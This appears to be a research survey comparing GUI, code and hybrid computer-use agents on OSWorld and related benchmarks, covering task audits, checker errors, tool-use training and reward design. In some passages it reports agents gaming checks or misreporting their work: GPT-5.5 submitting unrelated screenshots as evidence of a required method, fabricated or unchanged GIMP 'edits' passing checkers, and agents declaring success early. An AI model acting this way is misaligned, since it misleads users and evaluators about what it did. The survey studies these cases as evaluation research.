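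This makes the gains a poor guide to what tools would add elsewhere, though the benchmark still compares agents fairly because they all get the same tools. For the same reason, the count of 250 tasks that a tool can shorten, 69% of the benchmark, is probably too high. In MCPWorld, which relied mostly on existing servers, missing functions caused nearly half of the tools-only agent's failures, and the hybrid gained at most 4.5 points. The two benchmarks use different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. A more direct test would be to make tools from half of OSWorld's tasks and measure the gain on the other half.

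## Which OSWorld tasks can be done without the interface, and which cannot

Agents can complete many OSWorld tasks without looking at the screen, with estimates ranging from just under half to about four fifths. Much of that range comes from how strong the agents are and how the benchmark grades work done by script.

### Epoch AI's audit

Some time after the July 2025 update, one author at Epoch AI read all 361 tasks and judged whether a terminal alone would be enough for each, whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had serious errors. A second author also judged a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are estimates by informed readers rather than measurements of what agents did.

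| Class | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal is enough | About 15% | Force a frozen LibreOffice Writer to quit from the command line |
| Scripts can replace much of the GUI work | A further 30% | Fill each blank cell in a range with the value above it |
| Serious errors | About 10% | Calculate a median price, with a wrong reference answer |
| Depends on live websites | About 10% | Find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend |

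A task that contains an error or uses a live website can also suit a terminal, so the four shares overlap and their sum is not meaningful.

The user in the frozen Writer task explicitly asks for a command, but the intended method is less clear in other terminal tasks. For instance, a person might use the menus to install a VS Code extension from a file, but one terminal command does the same job. Tasks in the 30% class usually require some interaction with the desktop first. The user who wants the blank cells filled doesn't name the spreadsheet, so the agent has to find out which one is open before it can edit the file with Python.

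Most of the serious errors affect both clicking and scripting. In the median price task, the reference answer is 24.93, while Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task depends on an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI could not identify. The hotel task's checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable.

Epoch AI concluded that almost half of OSWorld tasks need little or no GUI use. The rest don't necessarily need the GUI. The audit considered what a terminal and Python scripts could replace, and coding agents have since completed well over 45% of the tasks.

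### Coding agents on OSWorld-Verified

In *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post of 11 May, Bowen Wang tested two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified. Bowen Wang installed OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code inside the benchmark's virtual machines and gave them each task's text, with no added policy for controlling the GUI. The post compares their scores with those of the same models as GUI agents:

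| Model | GUI agent | Coding agent, original grading | Coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% |

The coding agents trailed by 25 and 28 points under the original grading and by 7 and 10 points after the audit, so most of the GUI's apparent advantage disappears if the audit was right.

The post leaves the details of what the audit changed to an appendix. Without the appendix, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from accepting other methods, excusing broken tasks or removing tasks altogether. If the audit only turned failures into passes, it overturned about 39% of Codex's failures and 37% of Claude Code's.

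That is a much higher rate than a separate audit found for agents that work from screenshots. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 57 runs that OSWorld had marked as failures. In 8 of them (14%), the agent had reached a valid solution. Two more involved a broken task, in which the user wanted to see the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 25%, still well below the rates for the coding agents. The two audits may have used different standards, but the contrast suggests that OSWorld's checkers reject valid solutions more often when an agent uses code.

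The GUI scores in Bowen Wang's table were not audited. If 14% of the GUI agents' failures were also marked wrongly, correcting them would add about 3 points to each score, and the gaps would be about 10 and 13 points. The GUI agents and the coding agents also ran in different harnesses, so the comparison isn't matched.

### The same judge for both routes

A month later, *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provided a better comparison. The paper mainly presents a new benchmark, but it also tests GPT-5.5 on OSWorld as two different agents. One was GUI-only and used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other never saw the screen and acted only through shell commands and code, including a programming interface for controlling the browser. Both had the same tasks and, apart from the description of their tools, the same instructions.

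Li and colleagues replaced OSWorld's checkers with a judge, also running on GPT-5.5, that could read the benchmark's own checking rules, inspect the virtual machine and review everything the agent had done. The judge passed an agent that achieved what the user wanted, however it did so, but only if there was concrete evidence. The researchers then reviewed the judge's reasoning by hand.

| Application | Code-only | GUI-only |
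|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| VS Code | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| VLC (media) | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Multiple applications | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Thunderbird (mail) | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% |
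| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The overall gap of 1.8 points is less than one standard error, and chance could explain the gap for any single application too. However, the code-only agent needed about half as many steps, with 14.3 model calls per task compared with 29.0 turns for the GUI-only agent.

The judge may have scored the GUI-only agent slightly too low, because on tasks that are impossible by design it could miss a refusal that appeared only on the screen. Using the same model as agent and judge is another weakness, but it applies to both routes.

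Taken at face value, these results mean that at most 21% of OSWorld's tasks require seeing the screen. The true share is probably much lower, because the agent that could see the screen failed slightly more tasks than the one that couldn't.

The code-only score was also far above the 35.7% of CoAct-1's code-only version. The newer agent passed over 70% of the tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC, a group in which CoAct-1's version passed only 16%. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, and controlling the browser through code probably helped too. A program that clicks a button through the browser's programming interface is still using the web page. The Chrome result therefore shows that an agent can work without seeing the page, but it is little evidence about whether the agent could do the tasks without using the page at all.

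The routes also overlap in the other direction, since a shell command can take a screenshot or move the mouse. A code-only agent can therefore still operate the interface, though it gives up sight of the screen. On *WeaveBench*'s tasks, GPT-5.5 operated the mouse, keyboard and windows through shell commands 521 times, even though it had a dedicated tool for controlling the desktop.

### Correct results that a checker rejects

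An agent that does a task in an unexpected way can leave the computer in a different state from the one the OSWorld checker tests for. The agent then fails the task, even if the user would be satisfied.

One task asks the agent to change the background in VS Code. The benchmark's makers had marked it as impossible because the program's built-in options were insufficient. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that they hadn't considered that an agent could use an extension. An agent that completed the task with the extension therefore lost the point.

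Another task is to give the first two paragraphs of a document double line spacing. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line between them, but selecting them one at a time does not. Both documents look right, but the files differ. Scripts can produce the same kind of harmless difference. For example, an agent joining two CSV files has to decide what to do with the second file's header row because the user hasn't specified it.

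XLANG Lab dealt with many of these cases by accepting several reference results, ignoring formatting that doesn't affect the content, and treating calculated and typed-in spreadsheet values more flexibly. It mostly changed the checkers rather than the tasks, but it also added restrictions to some instructions, such as using only GIMP's built-in features. This restriction makes the task clearer and rules out a script that edits the image with another program.

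Some checks on the screen's state are reasonable. In one car rental task, the user says "show me the cars available" at Boston's airport, sorted by number of seats. An agent that downloads the list and replies in text has found the information but hasn't displayed the cars on the user's screen. The checker also requires noon pickup and return, which the user never mentioned. That requirement can fail a GUI-only agent just as easily as a code-only one.

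### Passes that the user would not recognize

Checkers can also pass scripts that should fail. In the task with the blank cells, a script can fill the cells in the file and pass even though the user's open window still shows the blanks.

An agent that misreads the screen after such an edit may undo its own correct work, as Agent S3 sometimes did. In one *WeaveBench* run, GPT-5.4 edited a Word file from the command line, but LibreOffice Writer showed an old version. The agent repeated the work and overwrote the correct file with an outdated one.

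Image tasks were the main source of undeserved passes in the OSWorld re-run. Li and colleagues report that the original checkers gave credit for some GIMP "edits" that were fabricated or pixel-identical, apparently meaning that the picture hadn't changed. For office files and multi-application tasks, by contrast, the judge restored passes that the checkers had wrongly denied. The errors therefore don't favor one route across the whole benchmark, and an audit that reviews only failures will raise scores too far. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their audit gives no rate of false passes.

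A lax checker can help a GUI-only agent too. In one task, the user can't click the right cell because the spreadsheet is zoomed in to 260%. The checker only tests whether the zoom level went down. Epoch AI found that an agent could shrink the page to an unreadable 10% and still pass.

Some tasks specify the method as well as the result. In one *WeaveBench* task, the user asked the agent to reorder a document's sections with Writer's Navigator panel and provide screenshots of the panel in use. GPT-5.5 instead edited the document's underlying code and submitted screenshots of unrelated dialog boxes. A check of only the section order would have passed this work. Across *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when a judge saw only the finished work and 33.3% when the judge also reviewed how the agent had done it. OSWorld requires less evidence of the method used, so its scores may be less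 inflated.

### Sorting the tasks

A task is impossible without the interface if the information it needs exists only on the screen, or if a program accepts the required action only through the interface. Many other tasks are harder without the interface but look impossible only because nobody has supplied a suitable command.

| Task type | Documented example | Without the interface |
|---|---|---|
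| Files and bulk edits | Collect contact details from a set of documents into a table (OSWorld) | Suits code |
| Spreadsheets | Fill blank cells with the value above (OSWorld) | Suits code |
| Settings and programs | Install a VS Code extension from a file (OSWorld) | Suits code |
| Exact image edits | Fill the background layer with green (OSWorld) | Possible, sometimes easier |
| Live web pages | Find the cheapest hotel on TripAdvisor (OSWorld) | Harder, usually needs control of a browser |
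| State inside an open program | Insert a picture at the text cursor (OSWorld) | Harder, needs a way to query the program |
| Functions without a command | Tick a box in the preview of a Joplin note (*WeaveBench*) | Harder until someone adds a command |
| Visual judgment | Find an emoji that displays wrongly (*WeaveBench*) | Impossible without an image of the result |
| CAPTCHAs | Drag a puzzle piece into place on a web form (*WeaveBench*) | Impossible in practice for many types |
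| Real-time control | Play a game that depends on timing (*WeaveBench*) | Impossible without live feedback |

*WeaveBench* was designed to include operations that can be done only through the interface or only through code, and it has the clearest examples of them. OSWorld has fewer such operations, which is consistent with the code-only agent's high score.

Image editing tasks fall into two groups. The code-only agent passed more GIMP tasks than the GUI-only agent, but only about four more. When the user specifies a color, a size or a layer, a script can make the change exactly. A script is much less useful when the agent has to judge whether two colors match or an object looks centered. The agent has to see the finished picture to judge that, though it doesn't necessarily need the mouse.

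A request can depend on something that isn't in any file. In one OSWorld task, the user wants a screenshot from the desktop copied to "where my cursor is located" in an open document, and the setup moves the cursor to the ninth line before the agent starts. A script that reads only the saved document can't reliably determine the cursor's position, although a script that can query the running program might.

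CAPTCHAs are tests that websites use to block automated visitors. Some measure how the pointer speeds up and slows down, and reject movements that a program generates. In a *WeaveBench* run on an online quote form, the agent got past a puzzle by dragging the piece across the screen, and it typed Chinese characters into the same form with a shell command. But agents that can see a CAPTCHA often still can't pass it. XLANG Lab had to replace some websites that were blocking agents, or route traffic to them differently, and Dong and colleagues found that CAPTCHAs stopped screenshot-based agents on another benchmark.

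*WeaveBench*'s list of screen-only operations seems too broad in places. It includes recalculating spreadsheet formulas, on the grounds that formulas recalculate after an edit in the application but not after a change to the file. Yet the code-only agent passed 91.5% of OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks, so either few of those tasks depend on recalculation or the agent found another way to recalculate.

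### Missing commands

In the Joplin example, too, a command that edited the note's text could probably mark the item as done, because the checklist began as plain text. Li and colleagues, however, describe the checkbox in the note's preview as having no command-line equivalent.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter by testing agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting states and checks for GUI and command-line agents. The command-line agents could change things only through a fixed set of commands for each application and could not edit files directly, so they had much less freedom than the code-only agent on OSWorld.

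GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the GUI and 24.3% through the commands. The newer GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% with the commands. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions the checkers tested. When they repaired the command sets, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%. They used the checkers' requirements to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is an upper estimate of what better commands would achieve. The increase still shows that many failures came from missing functions rather than from a need for the screen.

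In a sample of 80 failures by GPT-5.5, Zhou and colleagues attributed 75 mainly to missing or faulty commands. Other failures came from defaults that the GUI fills in, such as the name of a new object. An agent using commands has to know the convention, and it may create the right object under the wrong name. Applications also have rules that are visible in the interface but that no command reports, and agents tended to guess at these.

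The results by type of work partly match the OSWorld classification. GPT-5.5 with the original commands did better than GPT-5.4 with the GUI on documents (64.1% vs. 51.3%) and on 3D and engineering models (67.3% vs. 46.9%), but much worse on web tasks (35.3% vs. 88.2%) and audio editing (42.9% vs. 73.5%).

It also did worse on spreadsheets, at 47.2% compared with 61.1%. On OSWorld, the same model passed 91.5% of spreadsheet tasks when it could write any script. The tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests that spreadsheets suit code only when the agent has full access to the file or a good set of commands. WebArena's API-only agent was similarly limited, because the sites' APIs could not do half of the tasks in a sample.

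Researchers have also judged a minority of tasks in other benchmarks to be impossible from a command line. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) classifies 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, as solvable that way and the other 13 as needing the GUI. *OpenComputer* (2026), a desktop benchmark, excluded whole applications as unsuitable for a terminal before comparing terminal and GUI agents. On the remaining 343 tasks, the GUI agents still passed more than Claude Code did, but Claude Code averaged 141 seconds per task, about half as long as the faster GUI agent.

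## 2026: controlled re-tests in which tools help some agents and hurt others

Most earlier studies tested one set of tools with one or two models, which left open whether tools help agents in general. In 2026, three teams tested this more broadly or with tighter controls. On websites, official APIs helped every model, while tools built by a language model helped mainly weaker models. On the desktop, giving two closely related models the same tools raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

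### Official APIs and learned tools on the web

In *The Tool Illusion* (April 2026), Lou and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Penn State re-ran three earlier web agents with and without their tools: the 2024 hybrid, which uses official APIs, and *SkillWeaver* and *WALT*, which use tools built by a language model. GPT-4o did most of the tool-building for *SkillWeaver*, and GPT-5-mini appears to have done it for *WALT*. The hybrid averages 437 tools per site, *SkillWeaver* 88 and *WALT* 8.

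Each agent ran on five models. These are the WebArena results without and with tools, averaged over the five sites:

| Model | 2024 hybrid, official APIs | *SkillWeaver*, learned tools | *WALT*, learned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
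| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |

With every model, the official APIs added between 12 and 20 points, a gain of at least five standard errors. This is close to the test that the 2024 study lacked, because only the availability of the APIs changes. With GPT-5 the gain is 13.4 points, much less than the 24-point gap between the two different agents of 2024 and close to the 11.6 points that Chow and colleagues measured.

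For all five models, the gain was largest, or tied for largest, on the Reddit clone. That was the only site whose API was rated poor in 2024, so the rating again did not predict how much a hybrid gains.

The learned tools changed the scores much less. All ten changes were smaller than two standard errors, or about 5 points. On VisualWebArena, only GPT-5-nano's gain with *WALT*, from 23.9% to 31.0%, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

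*WALT* originally beat the 2024 hybrid by 11 points, but its agent did slightly better without tools in the re-test, so the lead probably came from a newer model and a better harness.

### The browsing agent behind the gain

With all five models, *WALT*'s agent scored 2 to 7 points higher without any tools than the 2024 hybrid did with its APIs. The APIs add a lot to the hybrid partly because it browses badly. Its harness joins two text versions of each page and truncates the result, but the input is still long and repetitive. *WALT*'s agent receives one simplified version of the page and a screenshot.

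Lou and colleagues also gave screenshots to the hybrid agent, using GPT-5 on two sites. The gain from APIs fell from 10.9 points to 6.0 on the shop's administration pages and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the Reddit clone. Chance could explain both reductions, but they fit the idea that APIs add less to an agent that browses well.

The study didn't test the official APIs with *WALT*'s stronger browsing agent, so the results don't show how much a good browsing agent would gain from them. The three agents may also have faced slightly different tasks, because one set of counts for *WALT* adds up to 788 tasks instead of the 764 that involve a single site. Such a difference would affect comparisons between agents but not the measured effect of adding tools to any one of them.

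### Who builds the tools

Earlier papers disagreed about which models gain most from learned tools. The results in *SkillWeaver* suggested weaker models, while those in *WALT* suggested stronger ones. Lou and colleagues argue that such tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that built them. They compare this to distillation, in which a strong model passes some of its ability to a weaker one.

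The three models that scored below GPT-5-mini in *WALT*'s harness all improved with its tools on both benchmarks, which is fairly good evidence that learned tools help weaker models. The evidence that they harm stronger models is thinner. GPT-5 lost between 0.9 and 3.5 points in all four of its comparisons, but each loss alone could be due to chance.

The team then changed the model that built the tools. On the Reddit clone, *WALT* tools built by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's score from 47.4% to 37.7%, while tools that GPT-5 built itself barely changed it, at 48.2%. GPT-5-nano rose from 17.5% to between 24.6% and 29.8%, with larger gains when a stronger model built the tools. But the test covered only one site per framework, chosen because the earlier changes there had been most distinct. Unusually large changes tend to be partly luck, so other sites would probably show smaller ones.

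One earlier result doesn't fit the rule. In the original *SkillWeaver* study, GPT-4o gained 7 points from tools it had built itself, and Lou and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the setup. This may be because a second model, o3-mini, was used in the later stages of construction, so the tools may have benefited from its programming ability.

### What makes a web tool useful

Many *SkillWeaver* functions do too much in one call. They carry out a long sequence, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, with loops and conditions that work only if the page is in the expected state. They also look for buttons by role and name, which can match several elements. A large share of these functions went unused by every agent on all WebArena tasks.

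Lou and colleagues recommend tools that perform a fixed, reusable operation and leave judgments about the current page to the agent. They also recommend covering the things users commonly want with tools that combine well, even if no single tool finishes a task. Their evidence for this includes how many different tools the agents used per task:

| Tools used | 2024 hybrid: share of tasks, success | *SkillWeaver* | *WALT* |
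|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11%, 39.0% | 21%, 42.1% | 45%, 56.3% |
| One | 37%, 50.3% | 54%, 39.2% | 37%, 43.6% |
| Two or more | 52%, 41.2% | 25%, 27.5% | 18%, 32.1% |

The hybrid combined tools far more often and did better when it did. However, each agent chose when to use tools, and tasks that call for several are probably harder. Unlike the learned tools, the official APIs also give direct access to a site's data, and the study doesn't separate this advantage from their advantage in coverage.

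All three agents used more tokens with tools than without, and the hybrid's use rose most, again because of its long list of endpoints. Only *WALT* took fewer steps with tools. *SkillWeaver* took about the same number, and the hybrid took more because it had to search for endpoints and read about them. A tool reduces the total only if choosing it and correcting its inputs takes fewer steps than the clicks it replaces.

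Lou and colleagues found a simpler way for strong models to use weak tools. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each *SkillWeaver* function as plain instructions. The instructions for shipping an order, for example, were roughly to open the list of orders, find the order, create an invoice, then go back and create a shipment. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with neither, probably because it could skip or adapt a step that didn't fit. GPT-5-nano did better with the functions.

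### Large drops on the desktop

In May 2026, *ToolCUA* reported much larger losses on desktop tasks. The research came mainly from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and some of the researchers had also worked on OSWorld-MCP. The team used 333 of the 361 OSWorld-MCP tasks, leaving out those that are impossible by design, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | GUI only | With tools | Change | Average steps | Who ran the GUI-only test |
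|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 28.2% | −0.8 | 19.2 → 19.3 | *ToolCUA* team |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | −3.0 | 25.9 → 18.0 | *ToolCUA* team |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 | 23.6 → 19.8 | OSWorld's makers |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | −12.1 | 25.0 → 26.2 | OSWorld's makers |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 48.4% | −13.5 | 23.3 → 19.1 | OSWorld's makers |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | +3.9 | 19.4 → 14.9 | *ToolCUA* team |

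For the Claude models and EvoCUA, a model trained to operate GUIs, the team took the GUI-only scores from official OSWorld runs. They then ran the models with tools themselves, using OSWorld-MCP's prompts. Both sets of runs used the same tasks and step limit, but different harnesses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's loss of 13.5 points is far too large to be chance, but it combines the effect of the tools with the effect of changing the harness.

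The comparison is closer to matched for the two untrained Qwen models, because the team ran both versions. They lost 0.8 and 3.0 points, and either loss could be due to chance. All the large drops are in the rows where the harness changed.

The team attributes the mixed results to agents getting confused when they can both click and call tools, and describes two kinds of error. Qwen3-VL-8B almost never used a tool, averaging 0.01 calls even in successful runs on tasks where tools help. Other agents used tools too readily, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, which averaged 3.8 calls in failed runs on tasks where no tool helps. But a failing agent often keeps trying things, so frequent calls may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

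### Training a model to mix clicks and tools

The team then trained their own model, ToolCUA-8B, to choose between clicks and tools. Few recordings of agents doing both exist, so they made synthetic ones:

1. They collected 10,000 successful recordings of tasks done only through the GUI.
2. A language model invented tools that could replace parts of each recording, such as one that opens Chrome's language settings. Nobody wrote code for these tools. The screenshot from the end of the replaced clicks served as the result of the call.
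3. The system put the original clicks back in place of some calls and removed those tools from the list. The finished recording therefore showed an agent using tools where it had them and clicking where it didn't.
4. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to imitate the mixed recordings. It then practiced about 5,000 individual steps at which a recording switched between clicks and tools.
5. Finally, the model practiced whole tasks in virtual machines with real tools, making 32 attempts at each task.

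Human reviewers checked 100 of the invented tool steps that an automatic filter had accepted and judged that 93% matched their screenshots. Of 50 steps the filter had rejected, they judged that 28% matched.

In the last stage, each attempt earned a reward with four parts:

Reward = format + success + 0.4 × tool choice + 0.2 × path length

The last two parts count only if the attempt succeeds. Tool choice is 1 if the agent used a tool on a task where tools help, or used none on a task where they don't, and 0 otherwise. Path length compares the number of steps, s, with the average a for attempts at the same task:

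- If s is below a, path length = 1 + (a − s)/a
- Otherwise, path length = e^(−(s − a)/(30 − a))

If the average is 15 steps, a successful 12-step attempt scores 1.2 for path length, which adds 0.24 to the reward. A successful 18-step attempt scores about 0.82, which adds 0.16. Failing quickly earns nothing extra, so the reward doesn't favor giving up early.

### What the training added

The trained model scored 46.8% with tools, compared with 28.2% for the model it started from. Better tool use explains only part of the gain, since success rose by 18 points on the 238 tasks where tools help and by 20 points on the 95 where they don't. *ToolCUA* also describes a version trained only on GUI actions with a similar amount of initial data, which reached 42.05%.

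The hybrid version scores 4.8 points higher than that GUI-only version, a gap of about two standard errors if the three runs behind each score are independent. Turning off the trained model's tools lowers its score by 3.9 points, though this difference is less certain. Both results suggest that the model gained something from tools, unlike the other models in the table.

It passed about 109 of the tasks where tools help, but called a tool in only about 36 of those, or a third, compared with about 80% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

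The 46.8% is also a poor guide to how the model would do on new tasks, because the test included tasks from its training. Of the 339 tasks it practiced on, 141 came directly from OSWorld and another 124 were rewritten or expanded versions of OSWorld tasks. However, the team kept all tasks that span several applications out of the practice stage. Success on these rose from 9.8% before any training to 18.5% after the imitation and single-step practice, and to 23.9% at the end, so some of the improvement carried over.

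Tools raised the model's score from 37.7% to 40.5% on 107 Windows tasks it had not been trained on. Tools also raised its score on Linux, but the Windows set is too small to rule out chance.

### Two versions of one model in the same harness

*Screenshots or Tools?*, from August 2026, avoids the harness problem. Its researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu or at universities, compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the Instruct version does not. Both used the same prompt template, 120 tools and 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks. At each step, a search system offered the 18 tools that seemed most relevant. The scores are averages of five runs:

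| Version | GUI only | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 |
| Instruct | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 |

Both changes are larger than two standard errors by the team's calculation. The experiment shows that the same tools can help one model and hurt a closely related one. It doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, because the two versions also differ in other training. The team acknowledges this and suggests a better test, running one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

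Other results are also inconsistent with a simple rule about reasoning. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in *ToolCUA* was a Thinking version, and its score fell by 3.0 points with tools. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was the same Instruct version in both tests, but it lost only 0.8 points in *ToolCUA*, compared with 5.9 in this test. The tasks and tool lists differed somewhat, but the harness may also affect how much tools lower an agent's score.

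The results for each application raise another doubt. If tools help or hurt through the agent's choices, the changes should occur mainly where the agent calls tools. Converting the published percentages into tasks gives a different picture:

| Where the change occurred | Thinking, tasks per run | Instruct, tasks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Applications where this version called tools | +6.8 | −4.4 |
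| Applications where it never called one | +5.6 | −14.0 |
| All 309 tasks | +12.3 | −18.4 |

Nearly half of the Thinking version's gain, and about three quarters of the Instruct version's loss, came from applications in which the model called no tools. In GIMP, which has no tools, the Instruct version fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. The paper attributes such changes to the altered prompt and to chance, but a drop of six tasks out of 26, averaged over five runs, is large for chance alone. Offering tools therefore seems to have harmed the Instruct version mostly by changing its prompt rather than through bad calls.

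### How agents misuse tools

Agents often didn't use tools that could have helped. At least one tool could help with 230 of the 309 tasks in *Screenshots or Tools?*, but the Thinking version called a tool on only 55 tasks and the Instruct version on 32. VLC has 12 tools, which apply to 16 of its 17 tasks, but neither version used any. The Instruct version also never used a spreadsheet tool.

Invented tool names were a smaller problem. The Instruct version made 97 calls to tools that don't exist, but all were in two tasks, so correcting this would hardly change its score. The Thinking version made no such calls.

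Wrong arguments seem to matter more, especially for tools with many settings. In the word processor, the Thinking version passed 42% of the tasks in which it called a tool and 82% of those in which it didn't. The team says this is because the model turned to tools on harder tasks and gave complicated tools wrong arguments. The exact rates are doubtful, since together they imply about 61% success in the word processor, where the five-run average was 45.2%.

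The tools can hide such mistakes. None of the 23 calls to a tool that finds and replaces text by pattern had the intended effect, nor did any of the 16 calls to one that converts file formats. The server still reported success, even when a search pattern had matched nothing, so an agent that trusts the report moves on with the document unchanged. Returning the number of replacements could help, though the paper doesn't test this.

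Agents also declared success too early. In runs with tools, the weaker Instruct version did so on 33.0% of tasks and the Thinking version on 21.7%. The paper gives no matching figures for GUI-only runs, so we can't tell whether tools contributed to the problem.

### Rewarding tool use

To test whether agents would do better if they used tools more, the same team trained the Thinking version with a bonus for tool calls. The model earned the bonus the first time it made a particular call in a task, if the call ran without an error and did more than read data, whether or not the task succeeded.

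Tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but accuracy on tasks outside the training set did not improve. Adding tool documentation to the prompt tripled calls to the suggested tools but did not increase successes. The team concludes that the model lacks the skill to use the tools correctly and needs examples of correct use more than a different reward.

That is consistent with the calls that ran but did nothing, since the bonus rewarded those too. But the test could easily have missed a modest improvement, because only seven of the held-out tasks involved spreadsheet tools.

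ToolCUA-8B first learned from thousands of examples, then trained with rewards that included a bonus for tool choice only when the task succeeded. When its team skipped the examples and kept the rewards, accuracy still rose, but the model made almost no tool calls for most of training. The results of both projects suggest that a reward alone does not teach a model to use tools well, but the projects differ in too many other ways to show which part of the ToolCUA training mattered most.

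Tools did not reduce input either. The Thinking version processed about 337,000 input tokens per task with tools and 313,000 without. Keeping two recent screenshots in the prompt instead of four cut input by about a third, but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, as much as the tools had raised it.

### Why Claude 4 Sonnet gained in one test and lost in another

Jia and colleagues found in their own test on OSWorld-MCP that tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 40.1% to 43.3%, but *ToolCUA* reports that tools lowered it from 47.7% to 43.5%. The scores with tools are nearly the same, so the disagreement comes from the GUI-only scores, which differ by 7.6 points, or by 8.8 using the 38.9% in the conference version of Jia and colleagues' paper.

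The two comparisons use different harnesses. Jia and colleagues ran Claude with and without tools in one harness, based on an agent called GUI-Owl, and warned that this might shift some models' scores. The official run that produced the 47.7% used an agent that XLANG Lab had adapted from earlier Claude software and the provider's examples, then adjusted after trial runs. Claude may work better in that harness. On the full benchmark, XLANG Lab reports 43.9% for GUI-only Claude, 3.8 points above the score in the GUI-Owl harness, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

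The task sets also differ, which may explain as much of the conflict as the harness does. Jia and colleagues counted all 361 tasks, while the later test left out the 28 impossible ones. Scores of 43.9% on 361 tasks and 47.7% on 333 both come to about 159 passes. If both describe the same official run, Claude passed almost none of the impossible tasks, and leaving them out raised its score by nearly 4 points.

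Leaving out the impossible tasks seems to have made little difference to Claude's score with tools, which was 43.5% on the remaining 333 tasks and 43.3% on all 361 (45.0% in the revised figures). On the full set, the official GUI-only agent and the agent with tools score about the same. There is a good reason to leave out impossible tasks, since an agent can pass them just by giving up, but most of the reported 4.2-point loss depends on leaving them out.

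Tool format is unlikely to explain the conflict, because both tests used OSWorld-MCP's tools and prompts. The tests may have used different reasoning settings. The example command in Jia and colleagues' code repository runs a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking mode on, while XLANG Lab didn't specify the mode for the official run in its announcement.

| Possible cause | Established | Still a guess |
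|---|---|---|
| Harness | *ToolCUA* compares runs from two harnesses, Jia and colleagues use one | How many points the change of harness cost Claude |
| Task set | *ToolCUA* leaves out 28 impossible tasks | That this raised the official GUI-only score by nearly 4 points |
| Tool format | Both tests used the same benchmark's tools and prompts | Whether another format would suit Claude better |
| Reasoning mode | The published example command turns thinking on | Whether the official run had it off |
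| Chance | The 3.2-point gain and the 4.2-point loss are both under two standard errors | Whether either would recur in new runs |

The matched comparison deserves more weight, and it favors tools by 6.1 points in the revised figures, nearly three standard errors if the three runs are independent. Neither team has published a matched comparison for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or EvoCUA, whose reported losses were much larger. Adding the tools to the official agents and changing nothing else would show how much of those losses the tools caused.

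## 2026: strong GUI-only models and new hybrid interfaces

The agents that lost points when given tools had scored between about 25% and 62% with the GUI alone. By August 2026, several GUI-only models had passed 80% on OSWorld-Verified, so a hybrid has less room to improve scores on short tasks. It has more room on OSWorld 2.0, where even the best agents fully complete only about a third of the tasks.

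### The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard

Xie and colleagues run the official leaderboard's tests themselves, under common settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, records which systems could use code. These are some of the leading entries, all with a limit of 100 steps:

| System | Code actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Yes | 90.2% |
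| Claude Fable 5 | No | 86.0% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 83.4% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 81.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.1% |

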